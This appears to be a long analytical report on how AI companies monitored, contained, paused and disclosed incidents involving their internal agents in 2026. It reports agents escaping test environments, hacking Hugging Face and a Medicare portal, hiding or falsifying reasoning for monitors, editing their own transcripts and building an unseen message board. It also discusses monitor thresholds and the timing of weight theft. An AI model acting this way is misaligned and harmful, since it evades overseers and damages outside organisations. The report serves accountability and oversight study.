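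Anthropic's access restrictions and monitoring have not always covered every agent. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among the episodes in the August document.

### Logging and monitoring

Anthropic's internal safeguards seem to have expanded during 2026 from mostly monitoring agents to also blocking their actions. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed after-the-fact checks on the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, along with monitoring of code changes and security. In April, after Mythos Preview arrived, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep the risk low. The August report listed measures that block actions under a separate heading.

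The main platform uses two kinds of monitoring together, according to September figures in Mint. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Across a billion decisions, that is roughly 21,000 for the month, or almost 700 a day. An offline monitor later checks the records for behaviour that develops gradually or across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person.

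A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents almost always behave well, or that the monitor lets too many harmful actions through. To tell the difference, a company can plant actions it knows to be harmful and count how many the monitor catches. Anthropic's August report includes evaluations of its offline monitor and a section on the monitoring's "important limitations", so the company has at least tried to measure this for one of the two systems.

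Any such system also depends on records that the agents cannot change, because a company cannot rely on logs that the agents could have edited. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that OpenAI agents involved in a July incident had tried to hide what they had done and modify their own reasoning transcripts.

### Human approval for risky actions

Human approval is the oldest of these limits and the hardest to apply at this scale. A person who spent one second on each of the billion decisions in August would need almost 32 years without a break. Companies therefore have to choose which actions a person reviews.

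Reviewing only the actions that the monitor blocked would be quite practical, since 700 a day at five minutes each would occupy seven or eight people. But this would not find the harmful actions that the monitor failed to detect, which are more worrying because it did not stop them.

The best-documented form of approval at Anthropic is code review. An engineer or an agent proposes a change to shared code in a pull request, and a reviewer examines it before it takes effect. Anthropic counts these reviews among its blocking measures. Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, slow its agents down, or let AI do more of the reviewing. AI review is the cheapest option, but it relies on one model to catch the mistakes of another,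 possibly closely related, model.

Anthropic does not treat its controls as sufficient on their own. In the August report, it rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model were seriously misaligned in every setting without the company knowing, though it calls such a model "very unlikely". Its overall conclusion that the risk is low therefore rests more on its confidence that its models are not misaligned in this way than on its ability to stop one that is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but had only the report to work from.

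The table separates what Anthropic describes as already in place from what companies have promised or outsiders have proposed.

| Limit | Stated as in place at Anthropic | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Review before internal release | A review process, first used for Mythos Preview | Stix and colleagues propose a system card before internal use |
| Staff access | Some settings reserved for employees | Stix and colleagues propose tiers based on need |
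| Agent permissions | Sandboxing and blocking classifiers | Frontier Model Forum members use or are researching sandboxing |
| Monitoring | Every action screened on the main platform; later review of records | OpenAI plans regular public reports on unauthorised behaviour |
| Human approval | Pull-request reviews; about 50 cases a week sent to people | Stix and colleagues propose a board to supervise internal deployment |

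Nearly all of the middle column comes from Anthropic's own account. The February and April documents show that the company added limits over time. That is better than leaving them unchanged, but it means Anthropic was using models internally before some of the present controls existed.

### The warning from Chan and Manning

On 29 September 2026, Manning and his GovAI colleague Alan Chan told reporters in Washington that AI companies often run their strongest models without important protections. Chan said that models no outsider has seen "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reported the briefing on 2 October in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

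Chan said that running models with cyber safeguards off and doing too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he did not name one. He also thought that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they had been using the model. If a company tests a model with its filters on and then gives staff a version without them, the published results describe a different system from the one staff use.

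Chan's warning carries some weight because of his co-authors on a recent paper. The day before the briefing, he published, as lead author, a paper on the possibility that AI could speed up its own development, written with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, among others. But the paper is about a future danger, and his co-authors did not endorse his comments about present practice by helping to write it.

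Chan's statement seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim to screen every agent action, but both may be true. The claim covers one platform in August, while the incidents Chan had in mind took place in test environments, where both companies have acknowledged turning protections off. OpenAI's were "intentionally not enabled", and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. The evidence suggests that a company can have good controls on its main platform and much weaker ones elsewhere, which is a narrower warning than the headline. To know how much internal use falls outside the controls, an outsider would need a list of every place where the company runs its models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic said in September it planned to give embedded evaluators access comparable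 to that of its own employees. Such a list would be a sensible first request for those evaluators to make.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

All of these limits depend on the company still having the only copy of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the standard scale for how well a company protects that copy. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the company could probably keep out.

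| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

The last two levels differ in how much priority the attacker gives the theft. A leading intelligence agency has many targets and spends a limited amount on most of them. At SL5, a company would have to withstand such an agency even when the theft is a national priority. Nevo and colleagues expected that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

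SL3 already covers insiders because many of the strongest outer defences do nothing to stop someone who is already inside the company. Multi-person authorisation prevents anyone from opening or copying the weights alone, so a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Anthropic stated in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it required two people to authorise access to its weights. The rule slows work, particularly when something breaks at night and only one engineer is awake. It also protects much less if the second person approves requests out of habit.

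In the same announcement, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits are practical because most legitimate outgoing data is small compared with the weights. The time needed to copy a model out is its number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes each one occupies, divided by the permitted rate.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. If the company limits outbound data to one megabyte a second, copying the model out takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At two bytes per parameter, it takes about 23 days. If the company raises the limit to ten megabytes a second, copying the one-byte version takes a little over a day, so a theft that began on a Saturday morning could finish before the office opens on Monday.

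The cap slows the theft, which helps only if the security team notices and stops the transfer before it finishes. If they stop it after three days at one megabyte a second, the thief has about a quarter of the file, which will not run as a working model. If they took two weeks to notice, the thief would already have the whole file.

Limiting bandwidth also interferes with ordinary business. A narrow connection of one megabyte a second can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text each second, at about four bytes per token, which is enough for a great many answers. But a large service would need more, and the company must also be able to move its own models between data centres. It then has to guard every exception approved for a large transfer.

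A cap does not stop somebody from carrying away the hardware that stores the weights. It does little to protect small but valuable files, since the code and notes that explain how to train a model might take only seconds to transfer out. It also does not stop a person or an agent from misusing the model without moving it.

It is difficult to establish how far each company has got with these measures. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security to stay uneven across the industry for as long as it depends on self-regulation. Of the four governance approaches they compared, they rated government-enforced standards highest for security, with the best prospect of defending against foreign states, but also the most burdensome for companies. As a less demanding step, they suggest giving developers access to the government's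 programmes for vetting personnel and for testing defences with simulated attacks. Vetting would be particularly useful against insiders, because a private employer cannot investigate job applicants the way a state can.

### Isolated test environments

Companies also need to isolate the practice machines on which they test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that the model can attack only systems that are part of the test.

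Testers often turn safeguards off for this work, because a refusal hides the ability they want to measure. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about what a thief could do with the weights if it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nearly all advanced cyber requests.

But this practice removes one layer of protection just when the testers are encouraging the model to do something dangerous, so the isolation has to contain the model by itself. In 2026 it sometimes failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes internet access in three incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, and calls the incidents a failure of operational security as well as of the models' behaviour. When a developer hires outside testers, containment also depends on how those testers set up their computers.

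Stricter isolation can make test results less reliable. An environment with no outside connections is the safest, but real attackers use the internet, and a model that cannot look anything up may perform worse than it would in their hands. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Models may also recognise an artificial environment as a test, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may do so more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, so good behaviour in an isolated environment is weaker evidence than it appears.

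Some of this conflict is avoidable. Refusal training and filters interfere with a measurement of ability because they stop the model from trying. A monitor that halts the run when it detects activity beyond the practice machines does not affect the result as long as the model stays within them. Testers can therefore run the test without refusal training or filters and leave the monitor on. Anthropic's August report lists offline monitoring during training and evaluations, which would detect that a model had left its environment only after it had done so.

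## What happens when a model acts outside its limits?

When a monitor reports that an agent has left its test environment, people have to decide what to stop. They may have to decide at night, while other copies of the model are working elsewhere in the company and customers depend on some of them. A containment plan is meant to settle most of that decision beforehand.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, looked for such plans at five frontier developers and found little. Inc. Russia reports that Guidelight defines a plan as setting out which permissions the company revokes, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company must shut the model down completely.

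### What the plan has to settle

The trigger is probably the hardest part of a shutdown rule to write. The monitor on Anthropic's main internal platform blocked almost 700 actions a day in August, so a rule that shut the model down after every blocked action would leave it permanently off. A rule triggered only by proven harm would act too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff noticed agents escaping from a test environment and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents got out again two days later without anyone noticing. Staff shut them down only after they had broken into another company's network. A rule requiring OpenAI to suspend every copy of the model after one confirmed escape might have prevented the second.

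A trigger also works only where someone is monitoring the model. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, and that the company did not seem to know its agents had built a message board for themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes wider monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) in which the model uses tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run those models.

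In the same post, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule sensibly makes the people who want to continue prove their case, since a team in the middle of an experiment will usually want to finish it. But an hour is long enough for 1,000 agents, working at the pace of Anthropic's main platform, to make about 40,000 decisions. OpenAI also does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree.

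The evidence behind an alarm may become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning. In November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). These claims are anonymous and secondhand. If they are true, an alarm that relies on written reasoning would be least reliable for the most advanced models, which most need one.

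After an alarm, the company has to choose which permissions to remove. After its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed every other job separately before letting it resume. A plan would set the order of these steps in advance, along with how far the restrictions extend. The company might suspend one agent, every copy of the model, or every model that it trained in the same way. The widest option is the safest if the fault lies in the training, but it is also by far the most expensive.

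Just after a model misbehaves, investigators may need to run it to learn why, and a hospital may be relying on a released version to check its software. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved work into its stricter environments. Any exemption for such uses leaves the model running, so the plan has to attach conditions, such as cutting the network connection.

When a company cannot tell what its model is doing or where all its copies are running, restrictions are no longer enough and it has to take the model offline, which still leaves the weights intact. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Companies also need someone who knows when to use that ability and has the authority to do so. An engineer on night duty should probably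 be able to stop a model without approval, because a mistaken stop mostly wastes computing time. Restarting a model by mistake can harm outsiders, which is a reason to require approval from someone senior who does not run the project.

The last question is what the company must show before it restores access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from earlier that year. Staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company withdrew access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Then it restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand, relying on OpenAI's account, reported that by 20 July this access had run for several weeks without any serious circumvention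 of the safeguards.

This is a reasonable list of repairs, but it sets no standard for passing. An outsider could check a restart condition only if it specified a test, the result the model needed and the person who would judge it.

### Guidelight's assessment

Guidelight scored Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI from 0 to 5 on six practices from its "Control" standard, using only public material. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of TechCrunch's reporting, lists some of the criteria, including logging and monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending a system after a rise in flagged behaviour, and independent checks. Publishing a containment plan was a separate item. The overall grades in the table come from La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*.

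| Company | Overall grade | Containment plan (0–5) | What Guidelight found | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | 3 | Repeated pauses after incidents and some steps for restarting, but no formal plan | It has a process for restricting, suspending or shutting down a model, and has used it |
| Google | D+ | 2 | A plan exists, but Google has not yet implemented its latest safety plans | The report does not cover all its measures; no answer on an undisclosed plan |
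| xAI | D- | 1 | Few concrete plans | No comment by the deadline |
| Anthropic | C+ | 0 | Withholding a model is not among the listed outcomes of its investigations | It would assess the risk, then decide whether containment was appropriate |
| Meta | F | 0 | No evidence of a plan or of an intention to adopt one | It pointed to its existing framework of risk thresholds and tests |

The mean score for containment plans was 1.2 out of 5. Anthropic scored zero but still received the joint highest overall grade. If the six practices count equally, a zero on one of them loses five of the 30 available points. Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's total by scoring three more points than OpenAI across the other five practices, and it may have needed fewer to earn the same letter grade. Its long risk reports and monitoring figures are the kind of evidence that earns points on those practices. The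 overall grade reflects how much safety work a company has made visible, and is a poor guide to what the company would do if a model escaped.

OpenAI's score of 3 also needs careful interpretation, because Guidelight awarded it largely for what the company did after its models escaped. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked the better score to the Hugging Face attack. A company with the same internal rules but no escapes would have had fewer pauses to cite and might have scored lower.

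Guidelight acknowledges the main limit of its method: a company may have a plan but keep it private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), an earlier review, met the same difficulty. It found no public control plan at several companies, while another company reported emergency measures without disclosing a formal plan. OpenAI's "process" may also be a complete containment plan under another name. The scores therefore measure what an outsider could hold each company to, not how well prepared it is.

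Even so, the replies from Google and Meta are not very reassuring. Either company could have confirmed that it had an internal plan without revealing the contents. Anthropic's answer is more informative. Assessing the risk first could prevent an overreaction to a harmless oddity in a test. But it leaves the trigger, the order to stop and the terms of restart undecided until stopping is most disruptive. A containment plan is supposed to settle these in advance.

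### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop work in 2026, regardless of what they had written down, and OpenAI did so several times. Its 18 August post covers most of the summer pauses, and *Path to Astra* dates the restart of its largest training run to 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October.

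| What stopped | Who ordered it | Stated reason | Condition for restart, or outcome | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-horizon model, before 20 July | OpenAI | Failures that existing tests had missed | New tests, monitoring and user controls; limited access restored | Company account only |
| Frontier models with code execution or internet tools in research clusters, July | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Review of each job under tighter isolation | Company account only |
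| Astra work below the new security standard, August | OpenAI | Possible Critical cyber ability | Move to stricter environments | Company account only |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks in summer | OpenAI | The attack and the findings about Astra | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Company account only |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | OpenAI | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Company account only |
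| External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, several weeks in summer | Anthropic | Models had reached real systems during tests | Lasted several weeks | Company account only |
| Other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, September | OpenAI | An agent got past an internet restriction | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Press reports of the company's statement |
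| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to approved users | Wall Street Journal report |

The September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training.) The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The cause matters because OpenAI promised to resume training when it was confident of additional safeguards, and the safeguards it needs depend on the problem it is trying to fix.

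At least part of that pause had probably ended by late November. OpenAI was then supplying GPT-6.2 Astra to approved customers for security work, which is hard to do without tools. On 24 November, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, drawing on Axios, described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who wanted their companies to stop developing the latest models immediately, which suggests that development was under way. Neither fact shows when training restarted, since OpenAI may have trained much of GPT-6.2 Astra before September. Nor do they show which safeguards satisfied the company or whether every kind of paused work has resumed.

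Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of decision, because a company can still use a model it withholds from customers. Some staff in the November dispute wanted to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to an Axios report quoted by Freedom Bunker. The objection is strong for a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault, because employees may give it wider permissions than any customer would.

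### Stopping alone, and restarting alone

These pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the two leading developers might release models on different timelines just as both were preparing for expected stock-market listings. The pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety. Some observers suspected that the companies' later calls for a slowdown were marketing, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. A well-publicised pause could raise the same suspicion, but delaying a developer's largest training run would be an expensive form of advertising.

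The pauses were also narrower than the word suggests. La Nación pointed out that OpenAI launched a model for teenagers in the same week it said it needed to slow down. The launch didn't contradict that statement, since the new model was a different product with its own controls, but most of the business was still running.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in September that companies wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. The summer's events support his claim for a single company over a few weeks, but they don't show that competitors will stop at the same point. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training. Anthropic later disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments, so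 the two companies differed less than their announcements suggested. But each had judged its own models by its own standard, and nobody had the authority to rule that either was wrong.

OpenAI also decides when development can restart. It has promised to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but that promise is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted in July, and OpenAI writes the standards for those safeguards. In August it let work on Astra continue where it met the new requirements. It restarted its largest training run four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

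None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. It had tightened its standards considerably by then, and the restart may have been justified. But the public condition for the largest run was "more evidence of alignment", and an outsider cannot tell how much evidence was enough. METR's later examination of the July attack helps corroborate OpenAI's reason for pausing, but it does not establish that every paused job stopped or that the safeguards worked when the jobs resumed.

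### Should companies publish the whole plan?

Publishing a containment plan would answer part of this complaint, but companies have reasons not to, including legal risk. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, argues that a company that makes very specific public statements and then fails to follow them may face claims of unfair or deceptive marketing. For example, a developer that promised to take a misbehaving model offline within an hour but took three would be much easier to sue than one that took just as long but had promised only "appropriate measures."

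State laws now require AI developers to produce frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports for different audiences, alongside their financial filings and marketing. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), if any of these conflict, the company may face action under securities, fraud or consumer protection law as well as the AI statutes. The risk is more serious for a company about to go public.

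In Bovens's terms, however, the threat of a lawsuit is the kind of consequence that accountability requires. Customers and regulators would learn very little from a promise that nobody could enforce. The legal argument is better understood as a complaint about unequal treatment, because a company that publishes a detailed plan takes on a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Common disclosure rules would reduce that difference, and California and New York have begun to write them. Careful drafting would also help, since a company can commit to pausing unless its staff can rule out a breach, as OpenAI has, without guaranteeing that every pause will succeed.

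Publishing a containment plan could also weaken security. A thief or hostile user who knew exactly what sets off an alarm could try to stay just below that threshold, and so could a model that had learned the plan from its training data. This risk is a good reason to keep detector settings, network layouts and the details of emergency access secret, but a weak reason to conceal who can order a shutdown or what the company must show before a restart, since neither fact helps anyone evade a monitor. OpenAI has already published the stages of its monitoring system and its 30-minute rule, which is more technical detail than some parts of a containment plan would need.

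Guidelight argues that procedures can be in place before an emergency and still be adaptable. This answers another objection companies might raise, that the technology changes too fast for a fixed plan. Adler told La Nación that such practices should be part of the development process, so they do not depend on the whims of whoever leads the company. He conceded that more active defences cost more and create more friction for researchers.

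The most practical compromise is to publish the rules for stopping and restarting, and let an outside auditor read the parts that stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices. An auditor could confirm that a private plan existed and that staff had rehearsed it, which Guidelight could not do from public documents.

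## Did containment hold in 2026, and who was told?

Containment failed repeatedly in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached outside systems they had no permission to enter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October. The damage in the July cases appears to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The companies did worse at telling victims, several of whom knew nothing until the developer contacted them, sometimes months later.

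### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in search of the answers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know whose model was running them.

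Hugging Face's investigators sent records of the attack to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Public filters turn away other honest professionals in the same way. The investigators finished the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the investigators had needed it.

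OpenAI says a security alert led its staff to discover the agents' activity on 19 July. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which relies on a conference talk by OpenAI, gives Hugging Face a larger part in the discovery. In his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its own agents were responsible.

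Either way, OpenAI moved quickly once it knew, but it took much longer to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. A promise to inform outsiders promptly is of little use if the news does not reach the people who would have to inform them.

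OpenAI commissioned a review of the attack from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. But it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the missed warnings or the discovery on 19 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of when it knew about the attack.

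### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. By the next day, it had found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, beginning in April. It notified the victims on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's working data.

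Notification came three days after discovery, over a weekend, which is quick. But anyone whose systems a model entered in April had by then gone 88 to 117 days without knowing, depending on the date of entry.

The search also missed a case. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 hacked an outside system in January and that Anthropic did not find out until August. The company announced it on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had left the first search to AI agents, which overlooked the incident, and that it then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many, and found nothing more. That is a serious effort, but it would be more reassuring if outsiders knew how often the improved search misses a case. Reuters reported that Anthropic notified everyone affected but gave few other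 details. The public therefore cannot judge how serious the January breach was.

### How long Australia waited

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

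The delay lasted 83 days. (Counting from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States, to 10 September in Australia gives 84, but that mixes two time zones.) For most or all of the first 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach. For the remaining 29, from 12 August to 10 September, it knew and did not tell the Australians. This second period matters more for accountability, because better monitoring would not have shortened it.

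The government was also responsible for some of the delay. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and staff rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September, so the public learned of them about two weeks after the agency did.

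### Who found out first

The table lists the four cases with the clearest dates. The last column shows the time between the event and the developer's first notice to the victim.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | Delay in telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | The victim | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July, from the victim; 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 days from the start |
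| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister | 83 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 88 to 117 days for a breach in April |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September | At least six months |

Other cases were reported in less detail. Meta said in August that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of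 a homicide in July, and that the company's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

Hugging Face found its intruder within days, while the developers took weeks or months to find the other breaches in the table. But Hugging Face is a technology company that uses AI to sort its security alerts, and other victims can't be assumed to protect themselves as well. Services Australia noticed nothing, and neither did a security company that one of Anthropic's models broke into. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing in October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email.

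However, victims may have detected more of these attacks than the table suggests. Hugging Face knew that it had been hacked but did not know by whom until OpenAI told it. Another company in its position might have blamed criminals, fixed the vulnerability and never learned that the attacker was an AI model being tested.

Journalists can't search a developer's logs, so they usually learn of an escape only after someone else has found it. Their reporting can make it harder to keep a known incident quiet, as in Google's case, but it does little to reveal one that the developer has missed.

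Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. The companies already had the transcripts, but nothing had prompted them to look, so without that attack several earlier breaches might still be unknown.

### How good is the companies' defence?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise that they came forward themselves. This is a strong point for Anthropic, because its victims had noticed nothing, it notified them within days of finding the breaches, and it published an account unflattering to its own models. There is also a practical argument for leniency. If a company searches 481 million transcripts and is sued over each thing it finds, its competitors will learn not to search their own transcripts.

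The defence is weaker for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, and OpenAI added that its agents were responsible. That was valuable, and perhaps nobody else could have disclosed it, but OpenAI was no longer choosing whether the public should hear of an attack. It did have that choice in Australia, and it waited at least 29 days. Kwon explained that OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" first and blamed the novelty of the situation. But OpenAI had faced much the same situation in July, when it told Hugging Face within about a day and published preliminary findings. The workload is a better excuse, since OpenAI said in the autumn that it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Even so, a breach of a national health insurer's website should have been a high priority.

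Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to leave out. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, after telling state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. Australian officials noted in September that the company planned to publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", which leaves OpenAI to decide when the six days begin.

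The second defence is that several breaches came from badly configured tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding with its contractor Irregular, the test machines were online. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

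That explains fairly well why a model would attack a real company. It had been told to break into a machine and had good reason to think the machine was fictional. But this doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the target was real, as it did in all four test runs that hit one company. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern here but rightly warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

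The misconfiguration in April does not excuse the failure to discover the problem until July. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs live, or properly checking the network beforehand, would have helped reveal it sooner. The contractor's part in the mistake is also a weak excuse, since the victims had no relationship with either company.

This argument is weaker for OpenAI. It had deliberately reduced safeguards for its July tests, but it had not given the agents open internet access, and they got out anyway. In the Australian Medicare case, the agent had a research question to answer and no instruction to hack anything. That case suggests that configuring hacking exercises better would not be enough, because a model with an ordinary task can also end up somewhere it should not be.

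### The Australian hearings

On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney to appear before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI, and he began by apologising. He told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to inform victims even when its information was incomplete. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

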